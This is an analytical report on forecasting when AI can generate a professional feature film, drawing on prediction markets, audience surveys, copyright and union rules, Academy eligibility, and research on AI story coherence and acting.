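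The market for 2030 has too few traders to keep its prices consistent. Manifold's price was 59% for a prompt of more than 100,000 words and 55% for one of more than 10,000 words, although the market's creator had said that success with the longer prompt could settle the shorter ones too. The conditions are also stricter than they look, because the system must be public and cost less than about $100 per film. At $0.07 a second, 90 minutes of footage costs $378 even if every clip is used. With the hobbyist's shooting ratio it costs about $3,000, and the price would have to halve every ten months to get under $100 by the end of 2030. One trader said that a copyright filter might block the crossover.

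Manifold's box-office date comes from only four people, so it is weak evidence. They gave an 11% chance that an AI-generated film would reach the market's box-office threshold in the years up to 2027. *Sanxingdui* would have had to earn about 370 times as much as it did to reach that threshold.

### Why the one-prompt price fell while video improved

The one-prompt market has by far the most traders. Its price fell from 38% in May 2025 to 26% in April 2026, although leaderboards showed the best models improving throughout. Both prices are far above Scott Alexander's own estimate when he made the prediction, which was about 2% according to one trader.

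Much of the fall may have happened because less time remained before the deadline, which FutureSearch takes to be 1 January 2028. Suppose that traders in May 2025 thought the film equally likely to appear in any month until then. With 31 months left, a 38% chance is about 1.5% per month. By mid-April 2026 about 20 months remained, and the same monthly rate gives 27%, almost exactly the actual price. At that rate the chance would be about 18% now.

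The match is less conclusive than it looks, because hardly anyone could have expected the film as early as 2025. If traders thought it could only arrive in the final year, they would have learned nothing from eleven months without it, and the price should have stayed at 38%. Other news would then have to explain the drop.

The biggest news was OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to close Sora and withdraw from video products. An automated trader on Manifold called this a major negative signal because the company that seemed best placed to solve the problem had given up. Other traders pointed out that closing an app doesn't necessarily end the research. One who had bet heavily on NO after the announcement admitted that the bet might have been hasty.

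Events since then have partly supported the doubters. Competition moved to Chinese companies, which took some of Sora's users, according to 杨, and lengthened their clips from 15 to 30 seconds within months. OpenAI's language model now directs video work on Higgsfield's platform, and a film made from one prompt needs direction as much as it needs video generation. Still, someone in the discussion under the hobbyist's post complained that progress has been slower than expected since January 2026 because the leading laboratories no longer compete to have the best video generator.

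A strict reading of the criteria also keeps the price down. In February 2024 a large NO holder wrote on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, that Sora's pictures were very good but its world was inconsistent, and that an honest interpretation of "high quality" and "to a prompt" favoured NO. A trader later suggested that Alexander might rule NO even if AI films existed, if he disliked their quality. These arguments predate the fall in price, so they can explain it only if more traders came to accept them. That could have happened as the first pipelines appeared and people saw how much a system can generate without making a good film.

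Better video doesn't necessarily raise the market price, because the price already reflects the progress traders expect. In May 2025, traders who gave a 38% chance were already assuming rapid improvement over the next two and a half years, and the release of Veo 3 that month hardly moved the price. One trader took this as a sign that the market was well calibrated, and another replied, correctly, that a single unmoved price can't show calibration.

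### Individual forecasts since the summer

FutureSearch published the most detailed recent analysis in July 2026. The company thought it "highly improbable" that AI would be able to make a 90-minute film of studio quality from a prompt by early 2028, but gave no percentage in the text. The clip lengths it cited (up to 20 seconds for Sora 2, about 15 for Kling 3.0) were out of date within weeks, but this barely weakens the conclusion, which rests mainly on story, acting, dialogue and editing. FutureSearch also argued that companies earn more from tools for filmmakers than they would from a system that replaces them.

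FutureSearch thinks the most plausible route to success is a pipeline in which a language model writes the film and directs short-clip models, perhaps in a private demonstration by a large laboratory. In September, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* introduced a system of cooperating agents meant to keep characters consistent and stop early mistakes from spreading through the rest of a video. This system and Higgsfield's ten-minute videos make FutureSearch's upside case a little more likely than it was in July, though neither involves a feature.

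The hobbyist is more optimistic and expects the problems with the Hodgson film to be fixed by the end of 2027, just before the one-prompt market's deadline. These problems are narrower than the market's criteria. They include a poor sense of timing, weak hearing and vision, and a habit of forgetting corrections during long sessions. When given about 400 lines of notes on a cut, the agents would deal with the largest groups of faults and then treat the job as finished. An agent that worked through all 400 lines would make a tidier film, but it would still need a good story. The hobbyist also thought every classic science-fiction novel in the public domain could be adapted by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

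### Multiplying the requirements

FutureSearch calls the criteria a "highly demanding conjunction", meaning that several requirements must all be met. A forecaster can give each requirement a probability and multiply them. The numbers below are illustrative and are for January 2028.

| Requirement | Probability | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: a system can assemble 90 minutes | 95% | 100% | 90% |
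| Continuity: people and places stay the same | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Performance: the acting is convincing | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Story: the plot holds an audience | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Builder: somebody makes the system and confirms it | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| All five | 9% | 52% | 0.3% |

In the first column of numbers, every requirement is at least as likely as not, yet the product is

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.09

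Multiplying in this way is valid only if the requirements are independent, meaning that meeting one doesn't change the probability of meeting the others. They almost certainly aren't, because a better language model would write better scripts, plan more consistent shots and reject more bad takes. A laboratory that had solved acting and story would also have a strong reason to build the whole system.

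The other two columns represent this with two equally likely worlds, one with fast progress and one with slow progress. Each pair averages to the number in the first column, so the forecaster's estimate for each requirement is unchanged. However, the chance of meeting all five is now the average of 52% and 0.3%, about 26%, which is nearly three times the first answer. It is higher because early successes are evidence of being in the fast world. Once the requirements for length, continuity and performance are met, the chance of a good enough story rises from 50% to 76%.

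In the extreme case, meeting the hardest requirement always means meeting the others too, so the probability of meeting them all is the smallest of the five probabilities, 50%. The same estimates for the individual requirements are therefore compatible with an overall probability of 9%, 26% or 50%. The 26% matches April's market price only by coincidence, because of the round numbers used as inputs. But the automated trader who estimated 12 to 15% and the traders who paid 26% could have agreed about each requirement and differed only about how the requirements are linked.

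The requirement that someone builds the one-prompt system has the most doubtful link to the other requirements. If FutureSearch is right about commercial incentives, excellent video tools might lead companies to sell them to filmmakers instead of building that system. Keeping the probability of a builder at 60% in both worlds lowers the overall estimate from 26% to 18%.

A long list of requirements can also artificially lower the estimated probability. If a forecaster replaces "story" with plot, dialogue and pacing and gives each 50%, multiplying them cuts the chance of a good story from 50% to 12.5%, though nothing about films has changed. Keeping it at 50% would require about 79% for each of the three, and people who fill in such lists seldom raise the other numbers.

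The product is just as sensitive to increases in the probabilities. If the five rise to 99%, 90%, 85%, 85% and 80% by some later date, the chance of a one-prompt film is just over 50%, up from 9%, even if they are independent. Someone can therefore consider the film very unlikely by 2028 and as likely as not a few years later, without expecting a breakthrough in between.

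## How do audiences, law, labour and money affect the date?

Audiences, copyright and union contracts have little influence on when AI becomes able to make a professional film from one prompt. They mainly affect whether anyone releases such a film and whether people watch it. Money affects when AI gains the ability as well as whether the film is released and watched. The distinction matters for forecasts because Scott Alexander's one-prompt market doesn't require a release, while the other three public questions can't resolve yes until a film reaches the public.

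| Factor | Fully generated feature | One-prompt film | Large audience or acclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of AI | Makes investors and cinemas wary | Hardly affects ability | Could delay it by years |
| Copyright in the film | Covers the human contributions | Covers little or nothing | Discourages spending on a release |
| Suits against model makers | Could make the best tools dearer or harder to get | Could slow progress if courts restrict training | Keep famous characters out of unlicensed films |
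| Union contracts | Bind the big US studios, not newcomers | Don't bind AI laboratories | Limit the use of stars and studio writers |
| Investment | Pays for better tools | May go elsewhere, but general AI progress helps | Pays for marketing and screens |

### What people say about AI films

In late July 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,085 US adults whether they preferred human-driven or AI-driven content of various kinds. Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* reports that about three in four wanted people to make their entertainment, and that opinion had barely changed as AI content spread. EMARKETER's *Humans still win the content race* uses the same survey but stresses that the preference for human work grew between 2023 and 2025, particularly for films. In either case, Americans had not become keener on AI films after two years of improvements in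 video models.

Public opinion of AI in film depends heavily on what the AI does. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 US adults in October 2025 which uses of AI in filmmaking they found acceptable.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% | +47 |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | +40 |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45% | 34% | +11 |
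| Generating a narrator's voice | 42% | 39% | +3 |
| De-aging an actor | 38% | 40% | −2 |
| Making trailers | 36% | 39% | −3 |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% | −7 |

The margin of error is four points, so the public is about evenly split on using AI for narration, de-aging and trailers. Support is far higher for using it in visual effects, although that involves generating pictures, which is what a video model does.

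A filmmaker can therefore benefit from describing generated pictures as effects, as Zack London does when he calls the method behind *Gods Don't Give Gifts* a new form of CGI. But Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026), based on another US survey, reports that viewers are most uncomfortable when AI generates the whole work or replaces human performers. London's film uses generated pictures throughout but human voices, so viewers may or may not see it as one of those cases.

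The producer, Edward Saatchi, is presenting the film to cinemas as animation because it feels more natural there, according to Inquisitr's *AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' opens in Los Angeles theater* (2026). He tells sceptical cinema owners that the story and the team are human, and some big chains have agreed to show it. The producer of a film made from one prompt could not make this pitch, even if the film looked better.

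Young people matter most to a film meant to grow out of an online following, and surveys of them conflict. In an April 2025 EMARKETER survey, 49.5% of Gen Z respondents said they liked an advertisement more when they knew AI had made it. *YouTube Is the Top Storytelling Platform for Gen Z and Gen Alpha* (Cobb, 2026) reports a University of California, Los Angeles finding that young people's opinions of AI sour as they get older. Luminate found that opinions were most sharply divided among the young. Some of the conflict may come from differences in what the surveys asked about, since people can enjoy a clever AI advertisement and still resent paying to see an AI film.

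Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, reports that a 22-year-old watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in a cinema in August noticed that an animated segment looked wrong and concluded that it was AI. He found it "really off-putting". Roth faced heavy criticism on social media after admitting that some scenes used generative AI. The case shows that a few generated scenes can attract hostility to a film otherwise made in the usual way, but online criticism doesn't measure lost ticket sales.

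### Ratings with and without an AI label

Experiments can separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad work by showing people the same piece and telling some that a person made it and others that AI did. In a 2023 study, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed participants only AI-generated pictures but labelled some of them, chosen at random, as human-made. Participants liked those pictures more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and monetary worth.

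In 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that telling readers AI had written a piece lowered their ratings by about 6% on average. They found no reliable way to remove the penalty. If a similar penalty applied to films, one that would have scored 7.0 out of 10 would score about 6.6, and a moderately better script could make up the difference.

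Such experiments probably understate the problem for cinemas. The participants had agreed to read or look before they learned who made the work, whereas a cinemagoer usually knows beforehand and can stay at home. A short text or a picture also takes much less patience than watching a generated actor for 100 minutes. But people already have trouble recognising good short clips as generated, so a studio that used such shots sparingly might avoid the penalty unless somebody disclosed them, as Roth did.

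### Why surveys are a poor guide to ticket sales

Ipsos asked people whether they preferred human or AI work in general, not whether they would refuse to see a particular film. Someone may prefer human-made films and still choose an AI comedy that friends recommend over a dull human-made drama. In a survey by the research firm NRG, covered by TheWrap, the largest group of respondents tended to say that AI use would not affect their interest in a piece of content. Both surveys could be right if many people prefer human-made work but only weakly.

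A film can also be a hit even if only a small share of the public sees it. At $12 a ticket, a film that takes $100 million in the United States sells about 8.3 million tickets, equal to roughly 3% of the country's adults. If three quarters of adults refused to see any AI film, the remaining quarter would still number about 67 million, and one in eight of them would have to buy a ticket. That would be difficult but possible. Most people who say they prefer human work would presumably not refuse to see an AI film.

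The required audience can be smaller still. London has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, according to Inquisitr. If 2% of them bought a $12 ticket, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* would take $360,000, more than *Sanxingdui: Future Past* took in three weeks. Saatchi hopes for much more, and compares the opportunity to *Iron Lung*, a self-distributed hit by a YouTuber. But many followers live far from a participating cinema, and all of them are used to watching London's work for free.

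Surveys can also overstate demand, because people who tell a pollster that they don't mind AI may still not watch an AI film. The wide release in January will be better evidence than another poll, though a success would partly reflect London's popularity, and a failure might only mean that the film is dull.

If an AI film finds a large audience, it may do so outside the places forecasters are watching. Cobb reports that YouTube is the top storytelling platform for the youngest two generations. A generated feature could reach tens of millions of people there without selling a ticket, but this probably would not count as topping a streaming service's chart.

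### Who owns a generated film?

US copyright protects only what people create. In a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a machine can't be the author of a work. The harder cases involve a person using a machine. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. It said a person can still hold copyright in human-made material that remains visible in the output, in sufficiently creative changes to the output, and in a creative selection and arrangement of generated pieces.

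The closest precedent for a film is the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that Kris Kashtanova owned the comic's text and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. By the same reasoning, the director of *Low Tide*, the invented film from the first section, would own the script and the edit, and there could be rights in the actors' recorded voices. A rival could not copy the film, but might be free to reuse a single generated shot of the harbour.

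Putting more work into the prompts doesn't change this. Jason Allen wrote at least 624 prompts for a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the Office still refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the parts Midjourney had generated from his claim. *Hell Grind*'s prompts of around 3,000 words may be protected as texts even if the resulting clips are not. A director who draws the opening frame of each shot has a stronger claim, because the drawing belongs to the director and may remain recognisable in the clip.

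A one-prompt film would have no human script, edit or performance to protect. Under the Office's approach, anyone in the United States could probably copy the whole film and show it for money. A studio would then have little reason to spend $50 million advertising the film, although it would be no harder to generate. The studio could fix this by hiring someone to rewrite the script and recut the scenes. That would make the film easier to own, but it would no longer be a one-prompt film. Copyright therefore gives companies a reason to keep people involved, even after the technology can make films without them.

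Other countries may grant copyright to AI-generated work more readily than the United States does. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected intellectual effort. If courts in China apply that reasoning to film, a company there would have a stronger commercial reason to release a fully generated feature at home than an American company would.

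### The studios' lawsuits

The studios' lawsuits against model makers raise a different question, whether companies may train on films and generate the films' characters. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. That month all three also sued the Chinese company MiniMax, which had advertised its Hailuo video service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

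The lawsuits' effect on the date depends on the remedy. US law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the maximum for a hundred works is $15 million. A large developer could treat this as a business expense. An order to stop generating certain characters would require filters but would not affect the model's other abilities. Only an order against training on films without permission could slow the technology itself, mainly in countries where the order could be enforced.

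A case about books suggests that payment is more likely than a ban. In June 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, and continued to develop its models. Film cases could go differently, because the studios can show images of their own characters that the defendants' systems generated.

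So far, legal pressure seems to have affected access to video models more than the models' ability. In February 2026 Disney sent ByteDance a legal demand over Seedance 2.0, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The Information reported the following month that ByteDance had paused the model's international launch. But Higgsfield used Seedance 2.0 for *Hell Grind* that spring, and ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 in July. MiniMax, despite being sued, had the top open model in Arena's December ranking.

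The lawsuits matter least to the one-prompt market. A public service might well refuse the example prompt, because Star Trek and Star Wars belong to different studios, but a laboratory could still show that its private system can make the film. The similar Manifold question for 2030 requires a public system, so a private demonstration wouldn't count.

### What union contracts restrict

The Hollywood writers' and actors' unions won their first detailed terms on generative AI after their 2023 strikes. Both agreements expired in mid-2026, so the terms below were the starting point for the contracts that followed and may have changed since.

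Under the Writers Guild's 2023 agreement, AI can't count as a writer, and a studio can't use AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio also can't force a writer to use AI, and must tell the writer if any material it supplies came from AI. A studio could still generate a first draft with AI, but it would save little if it had to pay a person on the normal terms to turn that draft into a script.

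The actors' agreement has different rules for digital replicas of real people and for synthetic performers, who are invented. A studio needs an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica. To use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise have played, the studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. This requirement makes synthetic performers slower and more expensive to use but doesn't forbid them.

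These terms bind only the companies that signed them, not Bona in China or the hobbyist who adapted William Hope Hodgson's novel. An AI laboratory can also test a film generator without hiring anybody. Union contracts therefore make it more likely that the first successful AI features will come from outside the big studios, from companies with less money for marketing and less access to screens. Those films will probably take longer to reach a large audience, though nobody has measured how much longer.

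Unions could also hasten adoption by accident. If another long strike stopped conventional production, cinemas and streaming services would need something to show, and generated films would face less competition.

### The Academy's definition of animation

Award rules affect whether AI films win acclaim more than whether AI can make them. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to roles that appear in a film's legal billing and that humans "demonstrably performed" with their consent. Screenplays must be human-authored. The Academy can ask for more information about how any film's makers used generative AI and how much of the authorship was human.

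The Academy doesn't ban AI. It compares AI to sound, colour and CGI, which also led to changes in its standards, according to NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). But its acting rule excludes invented performers such as Tilly Norwood, an AI character from the production company Particle6.

Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026) relays an IndieWire report that the Academy's Animation Branch rejected *Gods Don't Give Gifts* under the definition of animation, which requires that characters get their movement "by any human means". The film should not have had trouble with the writing or acting rules, because London wrote the script and people performed the voices.

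The filmmakers can reasonably argue in their appeal that animators have let computers calculate the movement of hair, cloth and water for decades. The Academy can reply that an animator using those tools still decides how a character moves, while a video model makes most of those decisions and a person accepts or rejects the result. This is a difference of degree, so a director who acts out a scene on camera and has a model transfer the movement to a generated character would be a harder case for the Academy than London's film.

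El Khyat reports that the team also submitted the film for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects. Its exclusion from animation doesn't remove it from those contests. A fully generated feature with a human script could still win a major Oscar, but a film generated from a single prompt could not compete as animation under the branch's current interpretation of the rules.

Critics can praise a film that the Academy has excluded. If Metaculus judges its question about acclaim by reviews, the Academy's rules matter only indirectly, because an awards campaign persuades more critics to see a film. If it judges the question by Oscars, the date could depend as much on an appeal or a rule change as on progress in AI.

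### Why OpenAI gave up on Sora

In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 of its characters to Sora for three years. Disney was suing Midjourney at the time, which suggests that it objected mainly to generated video it didn't control or profit from. The deal ended when OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026.

OpenAI cited demand for computing power elsewhere in its business, and said its Sora researchers would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics. Commentators put more weight on the app's falling downloads and the cost of generating videos that earned little. Some traders in the one-prompt market suspected OpenAI had lost faith in the technology.

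Each explanation affects the date differently. If computing power was the problem, OpenAI could return to video when chips become cheaper. If people got bored with making clips, companies that sell to professionals are at less risk, because studios buy video to use in other work. Doubts about the technology would be the worst sign for a one-prompt film, but other companies' progress since March makes that explanation less convincing.

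OpenAI's exit probably still removed one likely builder of a system that makes films from one prompt. Such a system needs both a video model and a language model that can write and direct. Google has leading versions of both, but few other companies do. For the rest, the most direct route is to combine products from different companies, as Higgsfield has done.

### Selling tools or selling films

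FutureSearch argues that companies will earn more from tools for filmmakers than from a system that replaces them, and studios' spending so far supports this. In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its film library for its own filmmakers to use. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in July 2025 that using AI to create a building collapse in *El Eternauta* took a tenth of the time that conventional effects would have taken. AI can save time on effects without understanding a plot, and effects are the use of AI that the public minds least.

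If tools like these work well, they may delay the first wholly generated hit. A studio that can generate the most expensive 20% of its shots has little reason to generate a conversation in a kitchen, which is cheap to film and depends on acting. Most films could come to contain generated shots without any film counting as "wholly" generated under a forecasting question.

Generated films are also too expensive for the home market for now. A streaming subscription offers thousands of films for perhaps $20 a month. At Google's current price, the footage for one generated film costs between $378 and about $3,000, depending on how much is wasted. If prices keep halving every seven months, that footage would cost $20 in mid-2029 with no waste and in early 2031 with the most waste. These dates could easily be wrong by years, and they don't indicate when AI will be able to make such a film, because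 a laboratory can already afford a $3,000 demonstration.

Companies that sell generated video may have a further reason to improve their models slowly, since they also charge for clips that customers discard. At *Hell Grind*'s estimated ratio of 63, a customer would pay about $24,000 for the footage of a 90-minute film, eight times as much as at the hobbyist's ratio. A model that needed fewer attempts per shot would reduce those sales. Competition limits this incentive, because customers can switch to a model that produces fewer unusable clips.

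One reply to FutureSearch is that a one-prompt film may not need its own product or budget. Companies are building agents that plan long projects, use other software and check their own work, mostly to sell them for programming and office tasks. The same agents can direct a film, and the hobbyist used them to do so without waiting for a company to sell a film generator. OpenAI moved computing power away from video, but film could still benefit if some of that power went into better agents.

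This matters for the earlier calculation with a fast and a slow world. With the same illustrative numbers, the chance of meeting every requirement by January 2028, apart from somebody building the system, averages 29% across the two worlds. The overall estimate also depends on the chance that somebody builds it, which is assumed to be the same in both.

| Chance that somebody builds it | Overall chance |
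|---|---|
| 30%, if it takes a large company's backing and few are interested | 9% |
| 60%, the earlier assumption | 18% |
| 95%, if a small team can assemble it from public tools | 28% |

The hobbyist's film makes the last row more plausible than it would have been a year ago, at least for assembling the system. It is weaker evidence about the models that make up the system. A small team can connect a language model to a video model, but it can't afford to train a leading version of either, so it depends on what larger companies choose to improve.

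Those companies have commercial reasons to improve most of what a film needs. Advertisers want products and faces to stay the same between shots, and businesses want agents that can watch a video and notice mistakes. Fewer customers will pay for precisely timed acting or a plot that develops well from one act to the next. Short serials for phones create some demand for drama, but an episode of a few minutes doesn't test whether a story can hold an audience for two hours. If general progress leaves a gap, it will probably be in acting and long-form storytelling, and someone would have to spend money specifically on films to close it.

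## Why do informed people disagree about the date?

People who follow AI film closely give dates that are years apart, partly because they have different kinds of film in mind. They also disagree about whether good shots add up to a good film, and whether AI can write, act and choose well enough to replace the people who do those jobs. Researchers have studied AI stories in some detail but have much less evidence about AI acting.

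### Three views

Forecasters who favor an early date expect studio-comparable films within a few years, because single shots are already good and they think AI agents will learn to direct. Anonymous traders have made the most detailed case for this view. In 2025, one trader on Manifold described a program that a hobbyist could already write. A language model would turn the prompt into a synopsis, scenes, scripts and shots; an image model would draw each shot's opening frame; and a video model would animate the frames. Another trader thought the most likely route was a language model good enough to use a 30-second video model as a tool.

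Better-known people have also given early dates, but mostly for less specific events. In October 2025, Elon Musk promised really good Grok films in 2027. Anthony Wood, chief executive of the streaming company Roku, predicted in January 2026 that "the first 100% AI-generated hit movie" would appear within three years, according to Strange (2026). Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, said in October 2025 that the first AI feature was two years away, according to 99 Jamz.

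Some forecasters don't expect AI to produce a feature film of professional quality until the 2030s or later. An automated trader on Manifold argued in spring 2026 that a two-hour film needs a plot that holds together for 7,200 seconds, characters whose behaviour develops, a director's sense of tension and rhythm, and performances that go beyond plausible movement. The trader called these "qualitatively different capabilities" from making clips. FutureSearch reached a similar conclusion in July.

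Ben Affleck said in January 2026 that AI was "very unlikely" to write anything meaningful or to make films "from whole cloth", according to The Independent's *Ben Affleck says AI 'very unlikely' to make meaningful films*. People with this view seldom name a year, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 thought AI would still be unable to write a genuinely good script in 2030.

On the tool view, people will keep directing, so a film made from one prompt is the wrong target. Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway explained this view in mid-2025 in Masters of Scale's *Hollywood's hottest AI partner*. He said a camera can help someone win an Oscar, but owning one is not enough. He thinks Runway's software likewise won't make a filmmaker's movie, but can save them a lot of time and money. The Korean director Yeon Sang-ho has made a four-part AI series in two weeks. But Baek (2026), in *AI movies make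 leap from short clips to big screen*, reports that Yeon and the Chinese director Jia Zhangke both stress the importance of human qualities in cinema.

The interviewer asked whether people would one day need only an idea to make a film. Valenzuela rephrased this as whether people could prompt an AI and get exactly what they want, and answered "kind of-ish". Getting exactly what one wants is a stricter test than getting a good film. A 20-word request leaves almost everything about a two-hour film undecided. That doesn't matter to someone who wants an evening's entertainment, but a person with a particular film in mind has to keep making decisions. The tool view is therefore much stronger as a claim about filmmakers than about audiences.

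### Is a film the sum of its shots?

One Manifold trader argued that at some point "length is just a parameter", and asked whether a 120-minute film takes any skill that a 90-minute film doesn't. The longer film probably takes very little extra skill. Going from a clip to a scene is harder, and a trader who already had a script doubted that AI could do it. This trader thought that choosing shots an audience can follow requires "a director's eye", even when the screenplay is finished.

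Someone replied that this sounded like what directors threatened by automation would tell themselves, and that most viewers don't notice such finesse. The sceptic answered that the problem was more basic. Films rely on unwritten conventions that help viewers know what to look at, and the models of 2025 hadn't learned them. For example, if a woman hides a letter in a drawer while her husband stands at the door, and no shot shows where he is looking, the audience can't tell whether he knows about the letter, however good each shot looks.

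The number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the number of shots. A trailer of 12 shots has 66 pairs of shots that might contradict each other, while a feature of 1,395 shots has about 972,000. The shots in most of those pairs are unrelated, but a human or AI director has to know which ones are related.

Finished films show that people can assemble generated shots into a coherent feature. Prof G Media describes a viewer who expected a lack of continuity and a walkout at *Dreams of Violets*, a 74-minute AI docudrama about the Iranian protests of January 2026, but the film had continuity and there was no walkout. The Korean science fiction film *Raphael* runs for 138 minutes, but Baek reports that it took 14 months of editing to keep the characters' appearance and movements consistent. The early view is correct only if AI can do that editing as well.

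Scientific American compares AI video to early cinema, which went from a two-second scene in a garden in 1888 to the 12-minute *Great Train Robbery* in 1903. The comparison suggests that length can grow quickly. But early filmmakers also had to learn how to tell a story by joining shots, and informed people disagree about AI's ability to do that.

### Can a language model plan a two-hour story?

In February 2024 a reader of Astral Codex Ten reported spending several weeks trying to get GPT-4 to plot a detective story and admitted "complete defeat". The model's outlines had too little detail to contain clues. When the reader asked it to add a clue to the fourth act, it either rewrote the whole plot or failed to change the other events the clue affected. It even struggled to summarise the first Harry Potter book with its causes and effects in order.

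Language models have improved greatly since then. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had various models write stories for 2,000 prompts, most of which called for 8,000 to 10,000 words. An AI judge looked for contradictions and had to quote the conflicting passages. GPT-5 made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52, and the weakest general-purpose model made 3.4. Mistakes about facts and timelines were the most common, and errors tended to appear around the middle of a story.

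The number of errors per page stayed about the same as stories got longer. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000, but it warns that this doesn't mean longer stories are easier.

A feature screenplay usually has 20,000 words or more. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) tested stories of up to 100,000 words. Their system writes an outline, then one chapter at a time. After each chapter, the model updates three lists: each character's current situation, past events that could matter later, and unresolved plot points, such as a clue that needs an explanation. It can also search earlier chapters to find exact details.

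The table compares this system with a simpler one that rewrites a summary after every chapter. Both used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Story length in words | Errors per 10,000 words, summary | Errors per 10,000 words, lists | Writing quality out of 10, lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 9.26 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 9.22 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 9.21 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 9.24 |

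With the lists, neither consistency nor quality got much worse as the stories got longer. This is evidence against the claim that AI stories must become incoherent at feature length. Generating a 100,000-word story with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost about $1.32.

These studies don't show how many errors an AI screenplay would contain, because the count depends heavily on the judge. At Wan and Chen's rate, a 20,000-word script would have about 15 contradictions, while at the rate Li and colleagues found for GPT-5, it would usually have none. Both studies also tested DOME, an older story-writing system, and its error rate, counted in the same way, was seven to nine times higher in Wan and Chen's study. The prompts and underlying language models differed, but a stricter judge probably explains much of the gap.

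A story can also be consistent but dull. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments in which human stories were less predictable than AI stories and scored higher on a combined measure of coherence, although the models came close on some parts of that measure. Predictability may hurt a thriller or a comedy more than a few contradictions would, since a plot that viewers can guess fails even if it is consistent.

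A test with ordinary viewers might be easier to pass than one with critics, and the one-prompt market requires only a "pretty good" film. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay readers preferred AI prose to the work of professionally trained writers, even though experts favoured the writers when the models had only a prompt. The writers and models were imitating the style of acclaimed authors, so the experiment provides little evidence about plot.

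Few studies test AI screenwriting itself. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) had more than 20 professional Chinese television writers score AI screenplays on a 12-point scale. Such writers are the right kind of judge, but the test used 32 separate scenes. *CML-Bench* (2025) evaluates film scripts with eight automatic measures. Neither study shows whether an audience would still care how a two-hour film ends.

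### Can generated characters act?

Schrader thinks acting without actors is possible because novelists already do something similar. He told Vanity Fair that a novelist describes a character's reaction in a "code of words", and he compares this to shaping a face and its emotions digitally (Particle.news, *Paul Schrader Predicts First Fully AI Feature in Two Years*). He plans a crime film with "AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors" (The A.V. Club, *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*). Drawn characters have moved audiences for decades, which supports his view.

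However, an animator knows the whole story when deciding how a character looks up, while a video model usually works from a description of the clip and perhaps some earlier pictures. If a woman in *Low Tide* tells her husband "You're home early", she might be pleased, suspicious or frightened. Any of the three could look convincing in a ten-second clip, but only one fits what she found in the previous scene. In a one-prompt system, the language model would have to choose the right emotion and describe it precisely enough for the video model to generate it.

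The generated acting in *Hell Grind* briefly moved one critic, so such acting can work at times. But people chose the takes, so a film made from a single prompt with the same tools would probably have weaker performances. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* provides less evidence about generated acting because people supplied the voices.

In a fair test of AI acting, viewers would watch a scene filmed with actors and a generated version with the same lines, then say which performance they found more believable. They would need to see several scenes from one story to judge whether a character changes. No such test seems to exist, so forecasters have to guess about acting, which may be the hardest part of filmmaking to automate.

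### Can an AI choose the best take?

Affleck said in November 2024 that "art is knowing when to stop," and he expected this to be very difficult for AI because it depends on taste (Fortune, 2024). Optimists reply that a system can generate many versions and keep the best. People already work this way. For the short film *Catacombs*, the director Kévin Mendiboure made 3,229 generations in 242 hours, or about four and a half minutes of work for each (Dean, 2026).

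How much selection helps depends on the judge as well as the number of takes. Suppose the quality of takes follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the judge's scores have a correlation *r* with true quality. The expected quality of the chosen take, in standard deviations above the average take, is then

gain = *r* × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected value of the best of *n* random draws. The table uses a perfect judge and one with a correlation of 0.6, close to what the MSVBench suite achieved for picture quality, consistency and motion separately. That suite compared whole videos from different systems, so 0.6 is only a rough guide to how well an AI would choose between takes.

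| Takes | Perfect judge | Judge with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

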